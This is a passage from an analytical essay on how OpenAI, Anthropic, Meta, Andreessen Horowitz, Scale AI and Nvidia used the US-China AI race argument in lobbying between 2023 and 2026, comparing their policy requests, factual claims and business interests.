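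By January, OpenAI was describing money that could have gone to AI as money waiting for AI. This is the clearest change of factual claim, the third of the four grades, in OpenAI's papers. It looks more like an ordinary exaggeration that grew each time someone repeated it without the footnote than like adaptation to Trump. The January wording was for state and federal officials of both parties, and nothing in it would appeal to Republicans more than to Democrats. The March figure may have been true, since investors were by then announcing enormous AI projects, but Lehane cited no source for it.

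The $175 billion was also small relative to the importance OpenAI gave it. OpenAI estimated that one five-gigawatt campus would cost $100 billion, so the sum would not pay for two. Eight days after the January blueprint, the Stargate partners announced plans to invest $500 billion.

### The "compute gap"

At CSIS, Lehane also warned of a "looming compute gap" between the computing power available to the United States and to China. The phrase suggests that America was behind, but a few minutes later Lehane said the United States was winning, though its lead was "not guaranteed". OpenAI's September paper likewise put China second in the world. It gave a Chinese target of 300 exaflops by 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second) but no comparable American figure, and neither the paper nor the speech included enough information to measure the gap.

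Lehane had better evidence about energy. According to OpenAI's November blueprint, China was building 23 nuclear reactors while the United States was building only a handful of new plants, and China had added as much nuclear capacity in ten years as America had in forty. That is a reason to expect the American lead to shrink if electricity is what limits AI. The argument is weaker if chips are the limit, because the United States was restricting China's supply.

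OpenAI made the same underlying claim to every audience. Altman wrote in July 2024 that America led but might not keep its lead, OpenAI repeated this in September and November, and Lehane wrote in March 2025 that the lead was "not wide and is narrowing". Lehane's version is gloomier, but DeepSeek had given him a reason to be less optimistic. The term "compute gap" was a dramatic name for the same claim.

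Lehane was careless with other numbers in the same speech. He said that a five-gigawatt campus would need about 17,000 construction workers and bring in about $20 billion a year in revenue, but the paper he was summarising gives 14,000 workers and $40 billion. He probably confused revenue with the effect on a state's economy, which the paper puts at $16 billion to $20 billion a year. This mistake halved the revenue, so it is unlikely that he made it to promote the project.

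### Was OpenAI only answering the question?

People who speak or write to policymakers usually address the topic they are given. The 2023 hearing was called "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence", so a witness would naturally propose rules. The CSIS event was about the growth of data centres, so Lehane talked about electricity. In March 2025 the White House wanted ideas for carrying out an order on American dominance in AI, and such letters normally begin by quoting the order. This explains most of the changes in emphasis, including the absence of safety from the two infrastructure papers and much of the vocabulary borrowed from Trump and Vance.

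A difference in audience does not explain why OpenAI stopped asking for licensing. The January blueprint has a section on regulation, and the March proposals begin with the subject. OpenAI could have asked for licences in either place, but both times it asked for voluntary tests and relief from state laws instead.

OpenAI's needs had changed as well. In May 2023 ChatGPT was less than six months old, and the company had to persuade the public and Congress to trust it. By mid-2024 it needed more land, chips and electricity than any AI company had needed before. Any company with those needs would ask either party for help with infrastructure and have less patience for anything that might delay a new model. Such a shift reflects new interests rather than a different audience, although the two explanations can be hard to tell apart from outside.

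The fairest comparison is probably within 2024, when OpenAI was speaking to both sides about the same needs at almost the same time. At a private meeting with Trump that June, its executives asked for investment and relief from environmental reviews. In September, the company gave Biden's officials a paper that asked for investment but didn't mention permits or environmental reviews, though OpenAI may well have raised permits in person when Altman met them that month. Permits appeared in OpenAI's November blueprint, after Trump had won. In March 2025, OpenAI specifically asked his White House to exempt AI projects from federal environmental review. OpenAI therefore put the request Republicans would like best in writing only after they had won.

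## Did Anthropic, Meta and the investors adapt their messages too?

After Trump won, Anthropic changed its vocabulary more than its requests. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for tight controls on chips both before and after the election, but afterwards the company said less about safety and softened its requests on regulation. Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Scale AI adapted less, mainly because their argument about China already suited both parties. All four argued that America must stay ahead of China in AI, but they recommended different and sometimes opposite policies. Nearly every policy was good for the business of the company that recommended it.

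The grades used for OpenAI apply here too: a change of emphasis, of policy request, of factual claim, or an outright contradiction.

### From fearing races to planning to win one

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, warned that rapid progress might set off "competitive races" in which companies or nations used AI systems they could not trust. It added that Anthropic generally kept its research on making models more capable to itself, because it did not want to speed up the field. In July 2023, under Biden, Amodei was already telling a Senate subcommittee that the United States had to secure its AI supply chain, from chip-making machines to the models on companies' servers, to keep its lead. He also argued for safety in that testimony, asking for a system of testing and auditing.

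He turned it into a strategy in October 2024. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, wrote mostly about what "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI, could do for medicine and poverty. He was gloomier about politics. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, since better propaganda and surveillance are useful to autocrats. His "current guess" at a solution was an "entente" of democracies, a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the research organisation RAND. It would work like this:

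1. A coalition of democracies secures the supply chain, builds larger AI systems quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. This gives it a clear lead, perhaps only for a while.
2. The coalition uses the lead to become militarily superior (the stick). It also offers the benefits of AI to any country that supports its efforts to promote democracy (the carrot). Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
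3. More and more countries accept, which isolates the worst adversaries. Eventually they too are better off giving up the competition and taking the benefits than fighting a stronger opponent.
4. The democracies may then be able to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Amodei called this an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

The third step is the weakest because it requires powerful adversaries to accept terms once they see they are losing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected a rival in that position to sabotage the leader's data centres instead. The physicist Max Tegmark raised a more basic objection in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, because nobody knows how to control AGI and a country that wins the race to build it could still lose control of it.

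Amodei published the essay a few weeks before an election in which he supported Kamala Harris, so he was not writing it to please Trump. Anthropic's biggest change on racing, from worrying about it to recommending that democracies scale up quickly, happened while Biden was president.

### Rules in October, chips in January

Anthropic returned to the subject of regulation on 31 October 2024. *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within 18 months because the time for preventing catastrophes was running out. It cited the speed of progress as evidence. In October 2023 Anthropic's best model could solve about 2 percent of a set of real programming problems, and a year later its successor solved 49 percent. The company feared that people would use such skills for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that an AI system would cause harm by acting on its own.

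Anthropic wanted the law to require AI companies to publish safety policies and the results of risk tests, with some way of checking that they were accurate. It also wanted incentives to make the policies good, and rules simple enough not to burden companies needlessly. It preferred a federal law but thought states should step in if Congress was too slow.

Anthropic's post never names China. It addresses the race only as an objection, in a question at the end about whether regulation would weaken the United States against "geopolitical adversaries". Anthropic replied that good rules would impose a small burden and that better security would make its technology harder to steal.

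Ten weeks later, on 6 January 2025, China was the main subject of *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage*, a short Wall Street Journal article in which Amodei and Pottinger (2025) mentioned China or the Chinese 17 times. They told the incoming administration that it could win a "historic advantage" for the free world and extend American military pre-eminence. They wanted it to stop Chinese companies from using shell companies to train models in third countries. They also wanted data centres in those countries to get American chips only if they met security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts, and the largest data centres to stay in the United States and its closest partners.

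Amodei and Pottinger rejected the objection that other countries would buy Chinese chips instead. They said that Huawei's chips were much worse and that no notable cluster of them existed outside China. On safety, they asked only that the administration assess the threats AI posed to national security. They did not mention binding rules for AI companies.

This is a large change of emphasis, but much of it came from the article's subject, export controls, and from its co-author, Pottinger, who had worked for Trump. Amodei and Pottinger's request to Trump was hardly partisan, since the AI diffusion rule that Biden's officials published a week later did much of what the article recommended.

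They were less careful about history. They described the controls as a ban on shipping China the high-end chips needed to train advanced models, and wrote that these "began during the first Trump term". Trump restricted Huawei's supply of chips in 2020, but the government first controlled AI chips as a class in October 2022, under Biden. Amodei knew this, because later in the month the article appeared, he wrote on his own website of an "initial round of 2022 export controls". The mistake is small, and a generous reader could take "these controls" to mean chip controls in general, but it still changed a factual claim in a way that flattered Trump, whom the article was meant to persuade.

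### What DeepSeek changed

Amodei wrote the website essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* after DeepSeek's R1 model had alarmed investors and caused Nvidia's share price to fall about 17 percent. He concluded that the export controls had not failed, although many people thought R1 showed that they had.

He argued that the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year, so a cheaper model was due around then, and this time a Chinese company happened to build it first. He judged DeepSeek's earlier V3 model roughly as good as American models seven to ten months older. He said companies spend such savings on training better models, so the best models keep getting more expensive. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and said building it would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars.

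American companies would certainly have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. Smuggling could not close the gap, because a $100 billion purchase would be impossible to hide, unlike one the size of DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips, worth about $1 billion.

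The argument depends on chips remaining the bottleneck and on a lead in AI producing a longer one. Amodei was more cautious about whether a lead would last, writing only that a temporary advantage "could be parlayed" into a durable one. He had good reason to care about chips apart from Anthropic's interests, because in 2020, before the company existed, he had helped document that models improve steadily with more computing power.

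He was also noticeably kinder to the Chinese than in his Wall Street Journal article. He called DeepSeek's staff "smart, curious researchers" and said he did not see them as adversaries. In a footnote, he explained that the goal was to prevent autocracies from gaining military dominance, not to deny them AI's benefits in science and medicine. He had offered those benefits as an incentive in October but left the offer out of the Wall Street Journal article. In February he discussed both the controls and his message to Chinese engineers with Schneider on ChinaTalk, whose audience follows China closely.

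In another footnote, Amodei corrected his statement to interviewers that DeepSeek owned 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The reports had described a mixture of H100s and two less capable types, so his original statement made China sound better equipped than the evidence supported. OpenAI's claim about $175 billion, by contrast, became more impressive each time the company repeated it.

### What Anthropic told the White House

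Anthropic sent its ideas for Trump's AI Action Plan on 6 March 2025, a week before OpenAI did. Anthropic called itself "an AI safety and research company" on its website, but Anthropic (2025) described the company to the White House as "a leading frontier AI model developer". The word "safety" appears in the submission only in the names of government institutes and the title of a report. The company wrote of American "dominance", the word used in Trump's order, and hoped that America would remain "dominant over China and our other adversaries". Anthropic left out "dominance" when it summarised the submission for the general public, and wrote instead of "technological leadership" and of striking a balance between innovation and risk.

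The idea of a coalition of democracies had almost disappeared from Anthropic's message. Anthropic used the word "democratic" once, in a warning about authoritarian governments that were courting AI companies with cheap energy. It credited chip restrictions to Trump's first term and said they were "subsequently enhanced", without saying that Biden had enhanced them. It also recommended Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI without mentioning him.

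China, however, comes up only about twice per thousand words, against 6.7 times in OpenAI's submission to the same office. The requests were also not what a company would choose if it mainly wanted to be liked:

- The government should stop sales of Nvidia's H20 to China.
- It should keep the AI Safety Institute, which Biden had created.
- It should tighten the diffusion rule by lowering the number of chips that buyers in most countries could order without review. The limit was 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million.
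- Countries at high risk of smuggling should sign an agreement with Washington before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips.
- The country should build 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027.

Anthropic also volunteered that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had shown "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. Few companies would say this about their main product to an administration impatient with talk of AI risk, but the disclosure supported Anthropic's case for government testing.

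Anthropic did retreat on regulation. In October it had wanted the law to require companies to publish safety policies, and soon. In March it wrote that the government should "encourage" companies to disclose more. It said developers "should be required" to test their systems if evidence showed critical risks to national security, but that the government first needed the capacity to gather such evidence. It set no deadline. A footnote still referred to the October post, so Anthropic had not disowned its earlier position, but an official who read only the main text would have seen a much milder one. This change in what Anthropic asked for was smaller than OpenAI's, which went from licences to purely voluntary tests.

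The change of government explains Anthropic's change of message better than the new facts of early 2025 do. Anthropic told the White House that its models were becoming more dangerous, which is a reason to ask for rules more urgently. The change of government is also the better explanation for what Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic executive who had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, told senators in December 2025. He said the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to protect America's lead.

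Amodei did not tailor everything he said to important audiences. According to the transcript of his March 2025 appearance in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, the host raised the cynical view that Anthropic's mission was "all marketing". Amodei later suggested giving AI models a button to quit tasks they found unpleasant, and admitted that the idea would make him sound crazy.

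### The missing commitments

Around the start of March 2025, Anthropic removed its voluntary safety commitments of July 2023 from its website without announcing the change. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed the removal. The missing pledges covered sharing information about risks and research on bias and discrimination, while a separate Biden-era pledge on sexual images stayed up, according to All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*, which retells a TechCrunch report.

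Within hours of the report, Anthropic said that it remained committed to the pledges and would add a section to its site to prevent confusion. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that co-founder Jack Clark also said the company would honour them. Trump's victory had not released the companies from their pledges, because the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) stated that they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues took effect, and Congress had passed none.

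The episode is weak evidence that Anthropic adapted its message. Companies reorganise their websites, and Anthropic may have removed the text by accident. But the pledge on bias was what Trump's allies disliked most, and Anthropic explained the removal only after someone had noticed it.

### Meta's case for open models

Meta used the China debate to defend giving its models away. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (July 2024), Zuckerberg rejected the argument that American companies should close their models to keep them from China. He wrote that this "will not work" because adversaries are good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies could not stop a determined thief. He argued that closed models would therefore end up with a few large companies and with Beijing, while American start-ups and universities went without them.

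Two days later Sam Altman published his own article on China and asked for better security at AI companies. Both men feared Chinese spies, but Zuckerberg thought better security would not stop them.

Zuckerberg's argument treats theft and free downloads as nearly the same, but a thief must get past somebody's defences for each new model and may get caught, while anyone can download open weights on the day of release. The South China Morning Post's *Meta’s Zuckerberg puts faith in open-source AI* (2024) pointed out that many Chinese technology firms still relied on American models, including Llama. Zuckerberg was, however, open about his commercial reasons, writing in his essay that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models and that he did not want to depend on a competitor's platform as Meta had depended on Apple's.

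Reuters published its report on Llama and the Chinese military on Friday 1 November 2024. The following Monday, the day before the election, Meta announced an exception to its ban on military use that would let American defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors use the model. Meta probably had the plan ready when the story broke, because it could hardly have lined up Lockheed Martin, Palantir and a dozen other partners over a weekend. It could not have known who would win the election, but the announcement was useful with either party because Meta could now tell China hawks that Llama was also helping the United States.

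In late January 2025, after DeepSeek had released R1 as an open-weight model, Zuckerberg told investors that the world would settle on one open standard and that it should be American. This was a better argument than the one about the thumb drive, and it responded to an actual event. He had also used China to argue for Meta's interests long before AI. In April 2018 a photographer captured his notes for a Senate hearing, which suggested answering any question about breaking up Facebook by saying that a break-up would strengthen Chinese companies. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he again asked for policies to reduce American developers' disadvantages against Chinese rivals, while Meta kept its larger Muse Spark model proprietary.

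### Andreessen Horowitz and Scale AI

Marc Andreessen barely changed his message. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called Chinese dominance of AI the technology's greatest risk and wanted American companies to build as fast as they could. The "Little Tech Agenda" of July 2024 applied the same idea to the regulation of start-ups. Andreessen held this view more than a year before he endorsed Trump and presented it to politicians of both parties, which suggests that, if anything, he chose a candidate who fit his message.

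On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Scale AI bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post to tell him that "America must win the AI war". Its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, asked the government to put more of its AI spending into data and computing power, and some of that money could have gone to Scale.

Six weeks later, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Wang and his two co-authors warned national security specialists against a bid for a decisive lead. The two statements are compatible if "winning" means staying ahead without trying to dominate, as the paper recommended, but few people who saw the advertisement would have understood it that way. Wang addressed the slogan to the president and gave the reasons for caution only in the long paper. TechCrunch reported that he also defended the slogan on stage in Qatar in February, to an audience that mostly disagreed with him.

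### One premise, opposite policies

The table sets these positions beside those of OpenAI and Nvidia as they stood in early 2025.

| Speaker | Main business | How America should stay ahead of China |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sells access to closed models | Tighten chip controls; restrict exports of certain model weights; protect laboratories from spies |
| OpenAI | Sells access to closed models; needs huge data centres | Build data centres and power plants; override state AI laws; allow training on copyrighted work |
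| Meta | Sells advertising; gives models away | Keep American models open |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Invests in start-ups | Regulate start-ups less |
| Scale AI | Sells training data; works for the Pentagon | Spend more public money on data and computing power |
| Nvidia | Sells chips worldwide | Drop worldwide limits on chip sales |

Some of these policies are incompatible. The government could not restrict the export of powerful model weights while encouraging companies to publish them online, or tighten the diffusion rule, as Anthropic asked, while withdrawing it, as Nvidia wanted. Google, which rents out computing power around the world and was one of Anthropic's largest investors, complained to the White House in March 2025 that the rule placed too heavy a burden on American cloud companies.

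The claim that America had to beat China was too general to support one policy over another, so members of Congress learned very little from hearing it. The choice of policy depended on narrower questions, such as whether a company could keep its weights secret, how soon Huawei would make good chips in large numbers, and how much a testing requirement would slow anyone down. Reasonable people disagreed about all of these, but each company usually settled on the answer that hurt its business least. Zuckerberg and Anthropic agreed that models were easy to steal, but he took this as a reason to give them away, while Anthropic took it as a reason to guard them better.

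This does not prove that anyone was insincere, because people also choose businesses that fit their beliefs. Someone convinced that computing power decides who leads in AI will probably start a company that buys a lot of it and also want to keep it from China. But it is still a reason to give a company's conclusions about China less weight when they match its interests than when they don't.

### Positions that cost something

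Anthropic provides most of the exceptions. In August 2024 California's legislature was considering SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and held them liable for certain catastrophes. OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic (2024) told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. This qualified support came only after legislators had accepted many of the company's amendments. Newsom vetoed the bill, but Anthropic had said it could accept a law that would bind it and that most of its industry opposed.

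However, the regulations Anthropic requested would have burdened it less than it might seem. In October 2024 it wanted the law to require safety policies modelled on one it had followed since September 2023, so competitors would have had more work to do. Chip controls had little direct effect on Anthropic because it sold no chips. They could annoy Nvidia, an important supplier, but Anthropic also used chips designed by Amazon and Google. Keeping the largest data centres in the United States and its closest partner countries was more of a sacrifice, because it would have ruled out some of the cheap energy that authoritarian governments were offering.

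Anthropic's positions hurt it most clearly in politics. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025, it praised Trump's finished plan but continued to ask for transparency rules and strict export controls. In October David Sacks publicly attacked its calls for regulation, and Amodei replied that the company agreed with the administration on "key areas of AI policy", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025). If Anthropic had only wanted favour, it would have dropped the subject, as OpenAI had dropped licensing. But up to March 2025 Anthropic had not lost any Chinese customers over its position on China, because it did not offer Claude there.

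## What did the companies stand to gain, and does that explain what they said?

AI companies cited competition with China in support of different requests, from new power lines to the right to train on copyrighted books. By December 2026 they had faster permits and more government business, which both parties were inclined to give them anyway, but no copyright exemption and no federal law overriding state AI rules. Self-interest explains fairly well which policies each company favoured. It explains less well Anthropic's quarrels with the Trump administration, which lost the company government business and led it to withdraw its newest models for part of June 2026.

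### What they asked for and what followed

| Request | Who pressed for it | What followed by December 2026 | Likely without them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and more power for data centres | OpenAI, Anthropic | Biden's order of January 2025; Trump's AI Action Plan; the permitting law of December 2026 | Mostly |
| Tighter chip controls | Anthropic | Limits on the H20, soon reversed; a rule on remote access in November 2026 | Mostly |
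| Looser chip controls | Nvidia | H20 and H200 sales to China; the end of the diffusion rule | Unclear |
| More government purchasing | Scale AI, Palantir, OpenAI | Biden's memorandum of October 2024; the Action Plan; Pentagon contracts | Mostly |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | OpenAI | No exemption; courts are deciding case by case | – |
| Federal pre-emption of state AI laws | OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz | The Senate rejected a moratorium 99–1; no law since | – |
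| Defeat of California's SB 1047 | OpenAI, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Governor Newsom's veto in September 2024 | Quite possibly |

The last column involves guesswork, but some of the guesses are fairly safe. Republicans promised faster energy permits in 2024, and power companies wanted them whether or not anyone built data centres. The AI companies probably helped to put data centres near the top of the list.

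The military was also buying more AI before OpenAI or Anthropic had a lobbyist. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Scale AI, whose chief executive told a House subcommittee that China was outspending America on AI, won a $249 million defence deal in 2022. In July 2025 the Pentagon offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Donations to Trump evidently did not decide who got one, since xAI's founder had been his largest donor and Anthropic had given him nothing.

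Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contained more than 90 federal actions meant to win the race, according to the Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race*. They included removing regulations, speeding up construction and buying more AI. The plan was good for the industry, although Trump's allies had drafted an order with much the same aims a year earlier.

The companies did worse where Congress or the courts had to agree. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites OpenAI's copyright request as an example of a company using the race to oppose a specific rule. Congress has not granted an exemption. Two federal judges in California sided with AI companies in June 2025, but they based their rulings on copyright law, not rivalry with China.

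Supporters of the moratorium on state laws relied heavily on the argument that the US was competing with China. Lawfare quotes a technology lobbyist who said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down" in the race, and advertisements warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The Senate removed the moratorium anyway. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot cancel those laws by itself. The industry has also tried to change who sits in Congress. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million to back friendly candidates and oppose policies that it says would help China gain "global AI superiority".

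Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The moratorium vote shows this is an exaggeration. The argument worked best for policies that many officials already wanted, and failed when it conflicted with something they cared about more, such as states' rights.

### California's SB 1047

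An early test of the argument came in August 2024, when California's legislature was about to vote on SB 1047, a bill on safety plans for the largest AI models. In letters dated 21 August, OpenAI opposed the bill and Anthropic cautiously favoured it.

OpenAI (2024) told Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, that it supported the goal of safe AI but Washington should set the rules. Its main reason was national security. The bill dealt with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and OpenAI thought federal agencies had the necessary expertise and states would dilute it by competing for the same few specialists. It added that a federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China", and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California.

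Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He had a point. A company can reasonably prefer federal rules, but Congress was not about to pass any. OpenAI said it supported three bills in Congress, which would have strengthened the AI Safety Institute, given researchers more computing power and paid for AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required a developer to test a model before releasing it.

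Anthropic agreed that national security was in theory a federal matter, but Dario Amodei wrote in his letter to Newsom that Congress would probably not act "in the necessary window of time", because serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years. Anthropic judged the costs of complying manageable for companies like itself, and it did not mention China.

Anthropic had bargained hard before reaching this position. In an earlier letter, it said it did not support the bill "in its current form". It wanted legislators to remove a new state agency that could prescribe safety methods, and to punish companies mainly after harm had occurred. Legislators accepted much of this, and Amodei described the result as about halfway between the original bill and Anthropic's proposal. He still worried that auditors and the state's attorney general could intervene too early. A sceptic could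 say that Anthropic weakened the bill and then took credit for tolerating it, but joining OpenAI in opposing the amended version would have been easier.

Opponents outside the AI laboratories used China as an argument more freely than OpenAI did. According to Transformer, Andreessen Horowitz paid for stopsb1047.com, a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had also written to Wiener with concerns.

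Newsom might well have vetoed the bill without any of this. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, wrote to him about it on 15 August, according to the House Science Committee Democrats, and Nancy Pelosi opposed it too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, also opposed it in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for something risky. The politicians' opposition was not entirely independent of the industry's, though, since several represented the places where it is based, and Lofgren warned that companies might leave.

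### Four explanations

There are at least four plausible reasons why companies talked so much about China. They can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | Each company uses China to argue for what its business needs, and stops when the argument no longer pays |
| Sincere belief | The company held the view before it was useful, and keeps it when it costs money or political favour |
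| Supplying an argument officials already wanted | Companies with opposite interests use the same words, and change them when officials' worries change |
| Newly hired political staff | The message changes soon after certain people arrive, mostly in the documents they write |

The dates suggest that policy staff were not the main source of the companies' argument about China. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI did not register a lobbyist until six years later. Amodei spoke to the Senate about securing America's lead in July 2023, before Anthropic had an in-house lobbyist. Chris Lehane and his colleagues probably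 did affect how OpenAI worded the argument, such as the repeated use of "freedom" in March 2025, but OpenAI was making it before they arrived.

Officials wanted to hear about competition with China. Biden's senior aides told Axios in January 2025 that they had calculated every move to keep China from winning at AI. At the Senate hearing that May, the Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, said America had to beat China, and the senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, said "we want to win against China", as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Altman asked the same senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". A witness who ignored China would have seemed unaware of what the senators cared about. This explains why Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic all used the same premise about China while asking for incompatible policies, but it does not explain why each company chose the policy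 it did.

China's progress, from DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, could also justify some of the companies' growing emphasis on the race.

### What researchers found

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the most careful study of the industry's influence in this period. In January and February 2024, Wei held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Two interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at European organisations. Wei showed them a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two of the other researchers then independently sorted the answers into categories.

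Experts named agenda-setting, which means influencing what officials think the problem is, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Ordinary advocacy came up in 13, influence through academics in 10, and control over information in 9. Most of the experts feared companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and one of them thought legal barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars.

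Wei and colleagues report that companies regularly told policymakers to avoid regulation so that the United States could win an "AI arms race" with China. They cite one interview and a press report, which makes this a credible account of a common tactic but doesn't show how common it was. Showing interviewees a list may also have encouraged them to pick items from it. The interviews took place before most of the hiring and all of the policy papers of 2024.

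Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, a company that persuades officials to adopt a good policy has not captured them. Most of the experts interviewed for the paper did not think that American AI policy had been captured. One congressional staffer said that companies support academics who already agree with them, which is easier than paying someone to change their mind. The same may be true of how companies promoted the race argument.

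*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, calling the story of a race for global dominance "a fiction", at least in its origins. A race needs two competitors who are trying to win, and he found that almost all of the stronger versions of the story came from the West. He thinks the real race is between American companies. Many of the people promoting the story stood to gain from it through investments or looser rules, and some recommended policies that would benefit them directly.

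He is persuasive about who promoted the story, but a financial interest doesn't show that they were lying. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on his work, also finds no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. It adds that China may feel forced to race if the American story takes hold. But China's intentions are not fixed, and its five-year plan of March 2026 cautiously mentions exploring paths to general AI.

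Transformer concedes that some of the promoters are "true believers", in an article that draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. It also discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, one of the companies the article criticises.

The Center for AI Policy, which wants Congress to require safe AI, published *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* on the day Altman's July 2024 article came out. In the response, the center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, called Altman's safety proposals "vaporware", a term for software that a company announces but never delivers. He said Altman was asking for investments that would help his business and offering only a vague international body in return. His criticism was mostly fair. OpenAI could answer that it had supported Biden's executive order and the AI Safety Institute, but neither required a company to get permission to release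 a model.

Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thought Altman wanted to make AI a "national champion", an industry that the government supports because the country's power depends on it. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* quotes Bade as saying that every new technology sector tries this. It also suggests that Altman became more specific because Kamala Harris had made the election competitive. This is doubtful, since Altman's own article appeared only four days after Biden left the race.

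### Chip sales after Trump changed course

Making a statement is easy, so a better test of a company's belief is what it does when its position starts to work against its interests. In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Any company that had supported chip controls mainly to please Washington then had a good reason to stop.

In January 2026 Anthropic's Amodei published a 19,000-word essay on the dangers of powerful AI and again called for controls on chips for China, Semafor reported. Later that year the company described two scenarios for 2028, one in which America has a commanding lead and one in which China is even with it and authoritarian governments set the terms. It asked Washington to do more to keep restricted chips from Chinese laboratories.

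ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects that Amodei made a similar argument in January 2025 but expected the decisive moment in 2026 or 2027, and asks why it had moved to 2028. A deadline that keeps moving is convenient for anyone who wants action now, although honest forecasters also revise their dates.

Another decision cost Anthropic more. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies more than half owned by Chinese interests, wherever they were based. Amodei later said this had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. The figure is his own, and the ban also made it harder for Chinese developers to copy Anthropic's models. But no law required the ban, and publicity alone probably doesn't explain it.

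Sincere belief best explains Anthropic's conduct here, but the case for it is weaker than it would have been in 2024. By the summer of 2026 Chinese models were taking customers from American ones, so controls that slow down Chinese developers now protect Anthropic's sales as well as national security. Kimi K3 outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models at roughly 40 percent lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

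OpenAI was much quieter, although Altman had asked for clear export rules in July 2024 and Lehane had wanted to keep the structure of Biden's diffusion rule. Axios reported that in the second quarter of 2026 OpenAI disclosed lobbying on copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy, while Anthropic's disclosed subjects included export controls. These descriptions are too general to prove that OpenAI's lobbyists never raised chips. But the difference is what one would expect if OpenAI was acting in its own interest, because it needed the president's help with data centres and had little to gain from opposing his trade policy.

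Nvidia's position closely matched its commercial interests. It called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks was a receptive official who had reached a similar view, that winning means a world that "runs on the American technology stack".

### Money and data centres in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies were an awkward subject for companies that described the future as a choice between democracy and autocracy. The United Arab Emirates has hereditary rulers and ample money and energy. Its fund MGX joined OpenAI's Stargate venture in January 2025, and in May OpenAI agreed to help build a huge data centre in Abu Dhabi.

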